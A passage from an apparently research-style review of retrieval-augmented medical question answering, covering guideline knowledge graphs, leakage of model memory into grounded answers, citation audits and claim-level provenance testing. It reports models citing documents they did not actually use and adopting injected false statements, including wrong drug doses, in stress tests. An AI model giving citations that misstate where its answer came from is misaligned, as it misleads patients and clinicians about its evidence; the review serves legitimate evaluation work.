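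The hybrid's search had higher context recall than the passage search (0.85 against 0.80). But it also gave the model ten pieces of evidence instead of eight, and the team did not test the passage system with ten.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also judged whether answers contained hallucinations, and flagged 43.6% for the graph, 13.2% for passages and 10.8% for the hybrid. The difference between passages and the hybrid is six answers and could easily be chance. To estimate the rate r for the answers that the hybrid wrote itself, the team solved

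0.108 = 0.448 × 0.132 + 0.552 × r

which gives r = 0.089. This assumes that the passage system's answers to the 112 fallback questions were exactly as risky as its answers overall. The fallback did not pick questions at random, so there is little reason to expect that.

The study did not test how well Gemini answers from memory alone. The team argued that other researchers had already shown that retrieval helps, but the evidence for strong models is mixed, and a graph can leave accuracy unchanged, as Mandarapu and Kunkunuru found with PrimeKG. Much of the advice on showering, diet or driving after surgery is common knowledge, so Gemini might have scored above 56% from memory, which would mean the graph made its answers worse. The team also used 50 of the 250 questions to tune the systems and kept them in the final scores, which may have inflated the results for all three systems.

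### Better graphs on cancer guidelines

More sophisticated graphs do much better than the Mayo Clinic's. *When to use Graphs in RAG* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared passage search with seven graph-based systems on guidelines from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of US cancer centres. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers. The table shows accuracy for passage search and four of the seven systems. Accuracy is scored out of 100 and combines similarity to a reference answer with factual agreement.

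| System | Single facts | Complex reasoning | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages with reranking | 64.7 | 58.6 | 65.8 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 66.3 | 62.0 | 63.1 |
| LightRAG | 63.3 | 61.3 | 63.1 |
| Fast-GraphRAG | 60.9 | 61.7 | 67.9 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 38.6 | 47.0 | 41.9 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that graphs have a clear advantage on complex tasks. In reasoning on the guidelines, three of the graph systems beat passages by about three points, and the other four did worse than passages. The advantage was larger on the novels they also tested, where HippoRAG 2 beat passages by ten points. Guidelines tend to put related recommendations close together, so a single passage may already contain the connection a graph would supply. The questions may also favour graphs, because the team generated them from networks of linked facts extracted from the text.

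HippoRAG 2 scored only slightly below passages on accuracy, but its summaries covered 46% of the relevant evidence, compared with 79% for passages. Such omissions are a risk in medical use because an accurate summary of treatment options can still leave out the one a patient needs.

How a system uses its graph seems to matter more than whether it has one. Microsoft GraphRAG groups the nodes into clusters and gives the model cluster summaries. In this test, this produced prompts of about 40,000 tokens and the lowest scores in the table. HippoRAG 2 uses the graph mainly to choose passages, and its prompts were about as short as those of plain passage search (roughly 1,000 tokens).

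### Turning a flowchart into a graph

Some of the most important information in cancer guidelines is in flowcharts, which lose their arrows when software converts them to plain text. *Using Clinical Guidelines, domain ontology, and LLMs for Personalized Leukemia Treatment Recommendations* (Xu, Dumontier and Sun) preserves the arrows by turning the NCCN guideline on acute lymphoblastic leukaemia into a different kind of graph. Each node is a decision or a treatment, and each edge is labelled with the condition for moving to the next node. For the patient with an eGFR of 38, a graph like this could have an edge labelled "eGFR 30 to 44" that leads to "metformin, at most 1,000 mg a day".

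Language models extracted the text and drafted a graph for each of three subtypes of the disease, and the researchers corrected the graphs by hand. They then compared four ways of answering: from memory, with plain text retrieved from the guideline, with text that preserved the tables and flowcharts plus instructions to reason in steps, and with the graph. The table shows guideline adherence on a scale from 0 to 1.

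| Model | Memory | Plain text | Structured text and steps | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.284 | 0.388 | 0.539 | 0.612 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.464 | 0.538 | 0.609 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4 | 0.475 | 0.549 | 0.631 | 0.662 |

The graph scored highest for every model, but structured text accounted for most of its lead over plain text. For GPT-4, the structured text and reasoning steps added 0.082, and the graph added a further 0.031. Bergamaschi and colleagues, who used no graph, found that condensed excerpts beat whole monographs, which also fits the idea that presenting a guideline well helps.

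A gain of 0.031 is weak evidence because the test had only 20 patients, all invented. The researchers took treatment paths from the graph, had GPT-4o write a patient to fit each path, and used the path as the correct answer. This favors a system that can read the same graph. Adherence was also scored by keyword, with a full point for each expected term in the answer, half a point for each term that should not have been there, and nothing for a missing one. An answer that listed every keyword, whatever the patient's condition, would score at least 0.5, which is more than GPT-4 scored from memory.

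*Developing an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Personalized Breast Cancer Treatment Plans* (Mohammed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2025) also compared a graph, retrieved guideline pages and a model alone, using the NCCN breast cancer guideline. Retrieved pages scored highest, with 100% adherence. The graph scored higher than ChatGPT-4 in the abstract (95.8% against 91.6%) but lower in the results table (92% against 94%). The researchers work for a company that develops such tools, and a single physician graded the answers. The scores are too close and inconsistent to show whether the graph or the model's memory answers better.

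### Telling the model which facts to trust

A graph built from guidelines can still contain many errors. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating construction-time knowledge quality into medical question answering*, extracted triples from Chinese diabetes guidelines and gave each one a quality score that stays with it when the system answers questions. The score is

Q = 0.3 × schema score + 0.7 × evidence score

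The schema score measures whether the entities and relation fit the graph's rules, for instance whether a "treats" relation starts from a drug. The evidence score combines the share of the three extraction models that found the triple (weight 0.3), the number of passages that support it (0.2) and whether a person approved it (0.5).

Suppose a triple fits the schema perfectly, two of the three models found it, and it appears in one passage. With human approval, its evidence score is about 0.77 and Q, which determines its tier, is 0.84, just below the 0.85 needed for the top tier. Without human review, it gets half credit for that component, Q falls to about 0.66, and the triple drops to the lowest tier. The search ranks triples by 0.4 × Q + 0.6 × relevance to the question. The model is prompted to rely on the top tier and not to present facts from the lowest tier as definite. It also receives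 the five closest guideline passages.

One test question asked which drugs people with high uric acid should take with caution. The graph supplied two drug classes, niacin-type drugs and diuretics. A retrieved passage added that people with high uric acid should take diuretics with caution, but people with gout should not take them. The graph search did not return that distinction, which could change a prescription.

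Hu and colleagues wrote 440 questions, 301 of which required specific facts from the graph. Using GLM-4-Plus, they compared answers from memory with several versions of their system. On the 301 questions, the model left out the required facts in 16.3% of answers from memory. The rate was 8.3% with graph and passages together, 5.0% when the search also used the quality scores, and 5.3% when the prompt also explained the tiers. The share of answers that contradicted the guideline was 16.3% from memory and 2.7% with the full system. In a blinded review, two diabetes specialists rated 100 answers from each condition. Answers from memory scored 4.21 out of 5, compared with 4.68 for the full system and 4.80 for an oracle condition with the correct facts.

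The study tested graph-only and passage-only conditions on the same questions, but its written results discuss only the combined versions. Those results support using both sources with quality scores, but do not show that a graph works better than passages. The questions came from paths in the graph, so the graph contained every required fact. The full system still left out the required facts for 16 questions, and for 15 of these, the search had failed to return them. GLM-4-Plus helped to extract the triples, wrote the answers and judged them, although the specialists' ratings point in the same direction.

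The team's error analysis shows that a graph extracted from guideline text can still be inaccurate. They tested the extraction on a newer edition of the guideline, with two models not used to build the original graph. Even among the triples that fitted the schema best, only an estimated 47.6% were correct. Experts judged 859 of 1,888 sampled triples wrong. Most of these misstated the guideline or confused its entities, but 57 turned advice for certain patients into a general rule. In a graph on kidney disease, that kind of error could lead to a full dose of metformin being recommended for a patient with an eGFR of 38.

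### Guidelines as a graph in *MED-COPILOT*

The largest of these guideline graphs covers 118 guidelines from the World Health Organization and 525 from NICE. *MED-COPILOT* stores each recommendation or decision step as a text unit and links it to the graph's entities and relations, including age limits and triggers for more urgent care. It can also retrieve similar patients from a database of 36,000 cases, half of them synthetic. The table shows GPT-4.1 mini's percentage accuracy on MedQA and on the clinical questions of MMLU, a broad exam benchmark.

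| What the model received | MedQA | MMLU clinical |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 84.6 | 86.8 |
| Ordinary passage retrieval | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Guideline graph | 87.0 | 95.2 |
| Similar patients | 85.1 | 91.4 |
| Guideline graph and similar patients | 91.2 | 97.1 |

The full MED-COPILOT system beat ordinary retrieval on both tests, but the graph alone did so only on MMLU. The paper doesn't specify which documents the ordinary retrieval searched. If it didn't search the same guidelines, the table compares different sources as well as different formats.

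### Which comparisons are missing

No published study appears to have used the same questions to compare closed-book answers, passages from full guidelines and a graph built from abstracts. The table lists the comparisons that would separate the effect of the source text from the effect of how a system stores it.

| Comparison | What differs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Graph against passages, both from full text | Stored form | Prabha and colleagues, Xiang and colleagues, Xu and colleagues, Mohammed and colleagues |
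| Graph against passages, both from abstracts | Stored form | None found for medical answers |
| Graph from abstracts against graph from full text | Source text | None found |
| Passages from abstracts against passages from full text | Source text | Search results only, in the study of amoeba papers |
| Graph from abstracts against guideline passages | Both | None found |

Some related experiments don't fill these gaps. *Biomedical Question Answering via Multi-Level Summarization on a Local Knowledge Graph* (2025) describes a system that searches PubMed abstracts, full papers, textbooks and reference articles together, so its results can't show what the full papers added. *Addressing accuracy and hallucination of LLMs in Alzheimer's disease research* (2025) compares graphs built from 50 full papers with GPT-4o on 70 questions from researchers, but not with a graph built from the same papers'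 abstracts.

Each of the four combinations of source and format has at least one comparison with closed-book answers. Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested passages from abstracts, Anuyah and colleagues graphs from abstracts, Vollmer and colleagues passages from guidelines, and Li and colleagues a graph from full publications.

The influenza graph of Li and colleagues raised accuracy by more than the oral-cancer passages of Vollmer and colleagues did, but this is no evidence that the graph was the better source. The model in the influenza study started from a much lower score and had more room to improve, and the two studies used different questions, models and graders.

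## What is parametric-knowledge leakage, and how is it tested?

Parametric-knowledge leakage happens when content from a model's memory enters an answer that should rest on retrieved evidence. The leaked content may be true, but readers won't find it in the cited document and can't tell from the answer that it may be out of date.

### How memory gets into an answer

In the simplest case, the model adds a fact from memory that the evidence lacks. Suppose a search for the patient with an eGFR of 38 returns only a passage on metformin, and the answer also recommends dapagliflozin. The recommendation is sound, but it came from the model's memory. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model correctly names the author of *Romeo and Juliet* although its only document, about Shakespeare's life, mentions just *Hamlet*. One proposed check compares the model's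 answers with and without retrieval, since identical answers may mean that the model ignored its documents. But the answers will also match whenever the documents and the model's memory agree.

Memory can also override the evidence. For example, a model may repeat the old eGFR threshold for SGLT2 inhibitors even though the passage in its prompt gives the new one. *HealthContradict* (2025) measured how often models keep a wrong answer after reading a correct document. Llama-3.1-8B did so in 66.5% of cases, and Meditron3-8B, a biomedical model built on it, in 38.3%. Both models are small, and some of these errors may be misreadings of the document, which look the same in the results as reliance on memory.

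The third form is the hardest to spot because the answer has a citation, which may be correct. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call it post-rationalization, meaning that the model answers from memory and then attaches a document that seems to fit. They call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. A model that remembers the metformin dose could cite the right guideline page without having used it, and the citation would look just as reassuring if the remembered dose were out of date.

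Wallat and colleagues estimated that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful in this sense. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, and a control. The model answered each question from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence of the answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary.

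On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, the citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (13%). On a set based on web pages, it moved for 25 of 864 (3%). It never moved in the control, which used the same prompt without the copied words. In another version of the test, the altered passage was one the answer already cited for a different sentence. The model went on citing that passage 79% to 90% of the time with the copied words and 100% of the time without them, so the copied words don't explain the high rate. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, so their 57% may be too high.

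The test shows that a model can choose a citation by matching words rather than meaning. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model could have read the answer in the passage it first cited. Three search agents, trained from the same model with rewards for correct final answers, cited no more faithfully than the original model.

### Benchmark leakage and temporal leakage

Researchers also use "leakage" to mean benchmark leakage, which includes the contamination problem from the dispute over clinical tools and cases where a model's search finds the test answers on the web. One of Khan and Bhuyan's agents had trained on questions from one of the test collections, so they added three collections that none of the agents had used. Benchmark leakage inflates test scores, whereas parametric-knowledge leakage can affect any answer, including answers to new questions.

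Temporal leakage occurs when a system answers a question using evidence from after the question's date. For example, a researcher might test whether a system could have predicted in 2019 that dapagliflozin slows kidney disease. If the search returns the DAPA-CKD trial, published in 2020, the test is invalid. The researcher can limit the search to earlier papers, which is called time-slicing, but the model may still have learned about the trial in training. Freeman and colleagues included two time-sliced examples when they tested SKiM-GPT for parametric-knowledge leakage.

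### The test with 20 breast-cancer drugs

The main leakage test of SKiM-GPT used invented abstracts. The system normally has a language model score how well retrieved abstracts support a hypothesis, from −2 (strongly refuted) to +2 (strongly supported), and the score is meant to depend only on the abstracts. The test covered 20 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for breast cancer, because a model should have learned in training that these drugs work. For each drug, the researchers generated abstracts that reported a benefit, no relationship or a negative result, and scored a matching hypothesis.

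| Text supplied | Hypothesis about the drug | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | It improves patients' outcomes | Strongly supported (median +2) |
| Invented positive abstracts | It improves patients' outcomes | Strongly supported |
| Five most-cited real abstracts | It improves patients' outcomes | Supported |
| Invented neutral abstracts | It has no relationship to outcomes | Strongly supported (median +2) |
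| Invented negative abstracts | Its relationship to outcomes is negative | Strongly supported (median +2) |

Without any text, the model gave these hypotheses a strong score instead of reporting that it had no evidence, which confirms that it can score them from memory. The neutral and negative abstracts test whether the model uses the text, because they contradict its memory, and the score followed them. The positive and real abstracts agree with the model's memory, so a high score for them could come from either the text or memory.

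The experiment therefore shows that memory did not override clear text. But every invented set of abstracts was one-sided, while a real search often returns a mixture of positive, negative and barely relevant papers. The experiment did not test abstracts that disagree or contain little evidence, which leave memory more room to influence the score. We also learn little from it about searches that find nothing, because the working system appears to withhold a score in that case. It did so for one gene and drug in a separate run, after its filter had rejected every abstract.

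SKiM-GPT also writes a justification with each score, and leakage there may not change the score. The model could score a drug at −2 because the abstracts support that score, yet justify it with a mechanism or side effect learned in training. Finding such additions requires checking each claim against the abstracts. The 20 drugs are also all well-known treatments for one disease, so the test doesn't show how the system handles a hypothesis that the model only partly learned in training.

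### When models trust the text too much

The result with negative abstracts is worrying for patients because the model accepted invented evidence against approved treatments. Freeman and colleagues wanted this behavior from a tool that grades literature, but in a medical assistant it would be over-deference, the same failure as when the Gemini models followed guidelines that were outdated or from the wrong region.

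*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early test, gave six models 1,294 questions, 249 of them about drug doses, and changed the answer in the accompanying document by varying amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Models did this more often when they were less confident in their own answer. When only the document was right, the models kept their own wrong answer in just 4% to 7% of cases, far less often than in *HealthContradict*. The *ClashEval* answers were single numbers, dates or names, which probably made them easier to accept.

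Models were better at rejecting absurd values than plausible but wrong ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the source gave as 30 mg. GPT-4o had answered 20 mg from memory. When the researchers changed the document to 45 mg, it answered 45, but when they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20. If the same pattern held for metformin, a model would reject a dose of 10,000 mg a day but accept one of 1,500 mg, which is common for other patients but too high for someone with an eGFR of 38.

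Newer models still have this problem. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 model configurations on 10,932 medical questions, first as written and then with one added false statement that supported a wrong option. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. With the false statement, models gave wrong answers to 51.5% of the questions they had first answered correctly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on the original questions (83.5%) but fell to 29.9%, so knowing more medicine did not protect it. False statements written like a guideline or clinical document were far more persuasive than those from a patient, which matters for retrieval because most retrieved text looks official.

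When the prompt also contained a true statement for the correct option, along with false ones for all the others, average accuracy recovered to 70.5%, but models still abandoned 18.7% of their originally correct answers. On the hardest set of questions, a search tool reduced the share of correct answers that Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned from 81.5% to 16.1%. The smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still abandoned 40.7% with search.

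The test probably makes the models look worse than they are, for two reasons. The false statement appeared alongside the question, and a model that has learned to solve exam questions may treat everything there as a premise. Also, a panel of clinicians, clinical students and researchers judged that the official answer was still correct after the false statement was added in only 84.3% of the items they reviewed, so some answers marked wrong may be defensible. The panel rated 38.2% of 89 responses as wrong, influenced by the false statement and potentially seriously harmful. This percentage doesn't apply to all answers, because 84% of the responses in this sample were wrong, compared with 62% in the whole test.

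A follow-up, *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), found that models were more likely to adopt a bare assertion than fabricated evidence, and least likely to disclose the assertion's influence.

True statements can mislead a model when they do not apply to the case. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without help. True statements that did not apply led them to the wrong option 29.3% of the time, compared with 75.4% for false statements that did apply. One weak model, OLMo-2-13B, raised the first figure; the other five averaged 20.6%. The missed MRI in the Google study was an error of this kind, because the advice to wait six weeks was correct for a different patient.

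Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how implausible the evidence can become before models object. They took 203 questions from Cochrane reviews, with the trials behind them, and replaced the real treatment with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison. Nine models mostly reported the trial results as if the treatment were real. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, swapping the treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. It is reasonable to accept a nonsense word, which could be a new drug, but not a bowling ball. However, the questions asked what the studies showed, so a literal answer may be a fair reading of the task.

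To see how this happens inside a model, the team trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from ordinary objects using Qwen2.5-7B's internal activations, and used it to track the word "toaster" through a set of altered trial reports. The model represented the toaster as an object at the first mention and as a treatment after about six mentions. This is one word in one small model, but it suggests that the model's own knowledge was active at first and lost influence as the evidence accumulated.

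### When retrieved abstracts contradict each other

Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025), in *When Evidence Contradicts*, studied conflicts within the retrieved evidence, which are more common in practice than invented trials. They asked six standard questions about each of 1,476 medicines, such as how to take it and what side effects it has, and took the reference answers from the Australian drug regulator's patient leaflets. For each question, they selected up to 20 PubMed abstracts from different years and used a classifier to estimate how strongly the abstracts contradicted each other. Five open models, most of them small, then answered using either the five abstracts most similar to the question, the five most contradictory or the five least contradictory.

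The team reports that the main score, which counts words shared with the leaflet, fell by 18.2% on average when the abstracts were contradictory. The published scores show a smaller fall of about 13%, from 0.131 to 0.114. The score was 0.118 even with the least contradictory abstracts, so about three-quarters of the fall occurred without much contradiction, probably because these abstracts were less relevant than the most similar ones.

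The score would also be close to zero for a model that responded sensibly to conflicting papers. The prompt told models to reply "Insufficient evidence" when the abstracts did not settle a question, and that reply shares almost no words with a leaflet. The study shows that similarity search often returns papers that appear to disagree, but it is weak evidence of how much the disagreement harms answers. Some of the apparent contradictions may also come from trials in different patients, which a classifier that compares single sentences could miss.

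### Why one instruction pushes in both directions

Developers commonly try to prevent leakage by telling the model to use only the supplied text, and this does suppress memory. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models 125 general-knowledge questions without any facts. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.299 when told to answer as best they could and 0.035 when told to use only the provided facts. Models given the strict instruction and a piece of a knowledge graph about an unrelated question scored 0.005, mostly because they declined to answer.

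A model does well to decline when the evidence is irrelevant, but wrong evidence is often relevant. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) changed one statement in a relevant document so that it supported a wrong answer, then compared two instructions. The strict one makes documents the primary source of truth even when they seem mistaken, while the other lets the model's own knowledge override them. The table shows results in per cent for 1,000 English MedQA questions. Adoption of the false answer is measured only on the questions each model had answered correctly from memory, and accuracy with the unaltered document is measured on all 1,000.

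| Models | False answer adopted: strict | False answer adopted: permissive | Accuracy with correct text: strict | Accuracy with correct text: permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven large API models | 24.0 | 11.1 | 91.4 | 89.6 |
| Four small open models | 40.3 | 23.4 | 80.1 | 79.4 |
| Four search agents | 49.9 | 40.1 | 84.8 | 84.8 |

The strict instruction increased adoption of the false answer in all 15 systems, and did so again on 1,000 Chinese questions. It barely changed accuracy when the document was correct. In a separate 500-question test of two small models, the instruction raised adoption of false answers by 14.0 and 9.7 points, while any gain in corrected answers was too small to distinguish from chance. The strict wording goes further than "use only the supplied text", so the milder instruction may have a smaller effect.

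Both effects have the same cause. Unless another document gives the right dose, a model can notice a wrong dose in a document only by comparing it with its memory. An instruction to set memory aside therefore removes both the unsupported additions and the means of spotting the error. Whether the instruction helps overall depends on how often each source is wrong. Suppose that in 1,000 questions the document is right and the memory wrong 50 times, and the reverse 10 times. If the instruction made the model follow the document 12 percentage points more often in both groups, it would correct six answers and make about one wrong.

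The gain may be smaller in practice. In *ClashEval*, models already followed the document 79% to 90% of the time when only the document was right, which leaves little room for improvement. They followed a wrong document less often, so there are more correct answers that a stricter instruction could turn into wrong ones.

*Reasoning-Search-Augmented LLMs* (2026) describes a stricter approach called "hard grounding", in which a system must support, cite, revise or withhold each claim. This makes answers easier to audit, but may leave questions unanswered when the search fails. Like less strict systems, it also can't stop a claim that a wrong document supports, because that claim passes the check.

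The instruction can also distort a leakage test. Canedo first compared a strict prompt with graph facts to a freer prompt without them, and the graph appeared to make answers to complex questions worse. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the apparent harm disappeared, and Canedo retracted the finding. The opposite mistake is to use the strict prompt for the closed-book baseline as well and treat its score as a measure of what the model knows. That would make retrieval look far more useful than it is, because the instruction stops the model from using its memory.

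Warning a model about bad evidence helps only partly. In *MedMisBench*, telling three models that the added context might be false, outdated or irrelevant reduced the share of correct answers they abandoned by 10 to 14 percentage points. Mo and colleagues had two small models answer from memory first, then showed them that answer next to the altered trials. The models became slightly more uncertain but still tended to accept the trials.

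## How can retrieved content be separated from what the model supplied?

To tell whether a statement came from the retrieved content or from the model, a tester has to break the answer into single claims and test each one with and without the evidence. Citations don't show where a statement came from, and neither does an instruction to use only the supplied text. Few evaluations run this test. According to *Framework for Grounding Healthcare LLMs in a Causal Knowledge Graph* (2026), most benchmarks that give a model graph facts measure only whether the final answer changed, not whether the model used the graph.

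### Testing an answer claim by claim

The test has four steps.

1. Split the answer into single claims and name the subject in each. "The limit is 1,000 mg a day" becomes "The limit for metformin at an eGFR of 38 is 1,000 mg a day".
2. Check whether the text the model received supports each claim. This text includes the question, which is where a claim such as "the patient has type 2 diabetes" comes from.
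3. Ask the same question closed-book several times and note which claims reappear.
4. Some claims will appear both in the evidence and in the closed-book answers. For these, alter or remove the relevant text, ask again and see which claims change.

One closed-book run is rarely enough to show what a model can supply from memory. If a model mentions a side effect in 40% of its closed-book answers, a single run would miss it 60% of the time, and the tester would wrongly attribute it to the retrieved evidence. Five runs would all miss it only 8% of the time (0.6⁵ = 0.078). The closed-book prompt must also allow the model to use its memory, because strict wording like Canedo's suppresses most of what the model would otherwise recall.

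The closed-book comparison can also suggest where unsupported claims come from. *PathGround* (2026) tested models on naming the biological pathways behind a list of genes. GPT-4.1's unsupported claims mostly named well-known pathways that share genes with many others, such as MAPK and p53 signalling. These two were also among the pathways named most often in the closed-book baseline, so the model was probably relying on the names most common in its training data.

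### A worked example

Suppose a system retrieves one passage from the ADA and KDIGO report and one from the British guideline, then answers the question about the patient with an eGFR of 38. The answer and test results below are invented, but the two guidelines do contain the supported advice.

| Claim in the answer | In the retrieved text? | In closed-book answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Take metformin as two 500 mg doses | Yes | No |
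| Check kidney function every three months | Yes | No |
| SGLT2 inhibitors suit patients down to an eGFR of 20 | Yes | No (they gave 30) |
| Metformin is suitable at an eGFR of 38 | Yes | Yes |
| The limit for metformin is 1,000 mg a day | Yes | Yes |
| Add an SGLT2 inhibitor | Yes | Yes |
| Pause metformin during dehydration | Yes | Yes |
| Dapagliflozin's usual dose is 10 mg a day | No | Yes |
| Long-term metformin can lower vitamin B12 | No | Yes |
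| SGLT2 inhibitors can cause genital yeast infections | No | Yes |

Let n be the number of claims, s the number that the evidence supports, and b the number that appear both in the evidence and in the closed-book answers. Then

from the evidence alone = s − b = 7 − 4 = 3

from the model = n − s = 10 − 7 = 3

undecided = b = 4

An ordinary support score would be 7 out of 10, but the share of the answer that depended on retrieval could be anywhere from (s − b)/n = 30% to s/n = 70%.

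To narrow the range, the tester changes one detail at a time and reruns the question. Both guidelines limit metformin to 1,000 mg a day, so the tester has to change that figure in both passages, say to 750 mg. Suppose the answer now gives 750 mg. When the minimum eGFR for metformin rises to 40, the answer no longer calls metformin suitable, and when the sentence on dehydration is gone, so is the advice to pause. But the answer still recommends an SGLT2 inhibitor after the tester deletes every mention of one. Three of the four undecided claims followed the text, so k = 3 and

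from the evidence = s − b + k = 6

from the model = n − s + b − k = 4

The fourth claim counts as the model's because it would be in the answer even without the passage. Deleting the passage shows that the model's memory is enough to produce the claim, but it doesn't prove that the model ignored the passage the first time.

Answers also vary from run to run, so the tester needs reruns with the original text as a control. For each claim,

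effect of the text = share of runs with the claim (original text) − share of runs with the claim (altered text)

If the 1,000 mg limit appears in nine of ten runs with the original text and one of ten with the altered text, the effect is 0.8. The altered value has to be plausible, since models in *ClashEval* rejected absurd doses. Even then, a model may replace it with the value from its memory. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this "harmful factuality hallucination", where a model corrects an apparent error in its source and produces a statement that is true but unfaithful to the text. A model that corrects the altered passage may still have read the dose from the original one, so the test can overstate the role of memory.

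### What audits of citations have found

Researchers have tested the support check far more than the other steps. SourceCheckup, a Stanford tool, automated it for medical answers. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024), written by four of the researchers, explains that the tool generates questions from Mayo Clinic pages, UpToDate articles and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. It splits each answer into statements, and GPT-4 judges whether any of the answer's sources supports each one. GPT-4's judgments matched doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another.

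One study tested five models on 1,200 questions. Even for the best model, GPT-4 with web search, no source supported about 30% of its statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Sources fully supported only 30% of its answers to questions based on Reddit posts. The version of the study published in 2025 covered seven models. Between 50% and 90% of their answers lacked full support, and about 30% of the statements from GPT-4o with web search were still unsupported, according to *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026).

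Newer systems have the same problem. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 HealthBench questions to Google in September 2026 and checked the AI summaries at the top of the results. The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of cited statements. A further 20.8% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. One summary advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages did. A summary's share of supported statements was unrelated to its accuracy by physicians' criteria.

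The 56.7% is a corrected figure, because the classifier that judged support made mistakes. It agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements, and in 16 of the 19 disagreements it had rejected a statement that the humans accepted. If a judge accepts a share t of the claims that really are supported and a share f of those that are not, the usual correction is

true share = (observed share − f) / (t − f)

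With t = 0.8, f = 0.1 and an observed share of 52%, the true share would be 0.42 / 0.70 = 60%. This corrects the overall rate but can't show which claims the judge got wrong.

If a model is asked for exact quotations, a program can do part of the check by searching the source for the quoted words. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested 14 models on 222 questions written from four American guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Every model received the same retrieved sections and had to attach a verbatim quote to each claim. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of claims that passed each check.

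| Model | Has an exact quote | Quote supports the whole claim | Quote or other text the model read supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most failures occurred because the quote left out a detail of the claim. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised a pregnant woman to take 81 mg of aspirin daily from 12 weeks, but its quote gave the dose and purpose but not the starting week. A tester who checked only the quotes would attribute 63% of that model's claims at least partly to memory. When a language model searched the rest of the text Claude had read, it found the missing support for about three-quarters of those claims. The support check should therefore cover everything the model received. The last column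 understates the weaker models, because the search did not cover claims that had no exact quote.

Two people labelled 70 cases and agreed closely with the automated judge of quotes (kappas of 0.86 and 0.81). But the same model also did the wider search, where any leniency would inflate the last column. The questions came from the guidelines, so the right text was usually available, and the team describes the test as close to a best case.

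The result also depends on how much of the cited paper the judge reads. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), models answered open biomedical research questions, and a judge compared 4,649 genuine citations with the claims they accompanied. The judge rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partially supporting it and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second judge rated 10.6% as the wrong paper. Both read only titles and abstracts, so the full papers may have fully supported some of the claims rated as partially supported. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), a judge compared 200 claims from a graph-based system with the abstracts they cited. The abstracts entailed 53% of the claims and contradicted 1%, and the rest were on topic but did not state the claim.

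An older check is whether the reference exists. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* examined 2,736 references that ChatGPT-5 gave for 70 orthopaedic recommendations. About 7% were invented, and only 49% were correct in every detail. The PubMed IDs were wrong 37% of the time, which is a problem because the ID is the quickest way for a reader to find the paper.

### Checking and correcting single facts

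Some systems run the support check before the user sees the answer. Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, had GPT-4o answer cancer questions from retrieved guideline passages and split each answer into a median of seven atomic facts. For each fact, the system searched the guidelines again and used the seven closest passages to judge the fact true or false. It rewrote false facts, checked them again up to three times, and then rewrote the answer.

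| Question set | Questions | Wrong facts caught | Flagged facts that were wrong | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer (used to tune the system) | 50 | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer | 60 | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real tumour-board cases | 40 | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 65 | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

On the three sets the team had not used for tuning, the checker missed about half of the wrong facts. The 80% hallucination detection rate reported in the abstract is for MedGemma, a smaller medical model, on the tuning set. GPT-4o detected between 0% and 50%. Each set had at most about ten hallucinations among its 404 to 519 facts, so one more or fewer would change these rates a lot. The largest gain, on the tumour-board cases, is based on the ratings of one supervised scientist, whereas four blinded physicians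 rated the second set.

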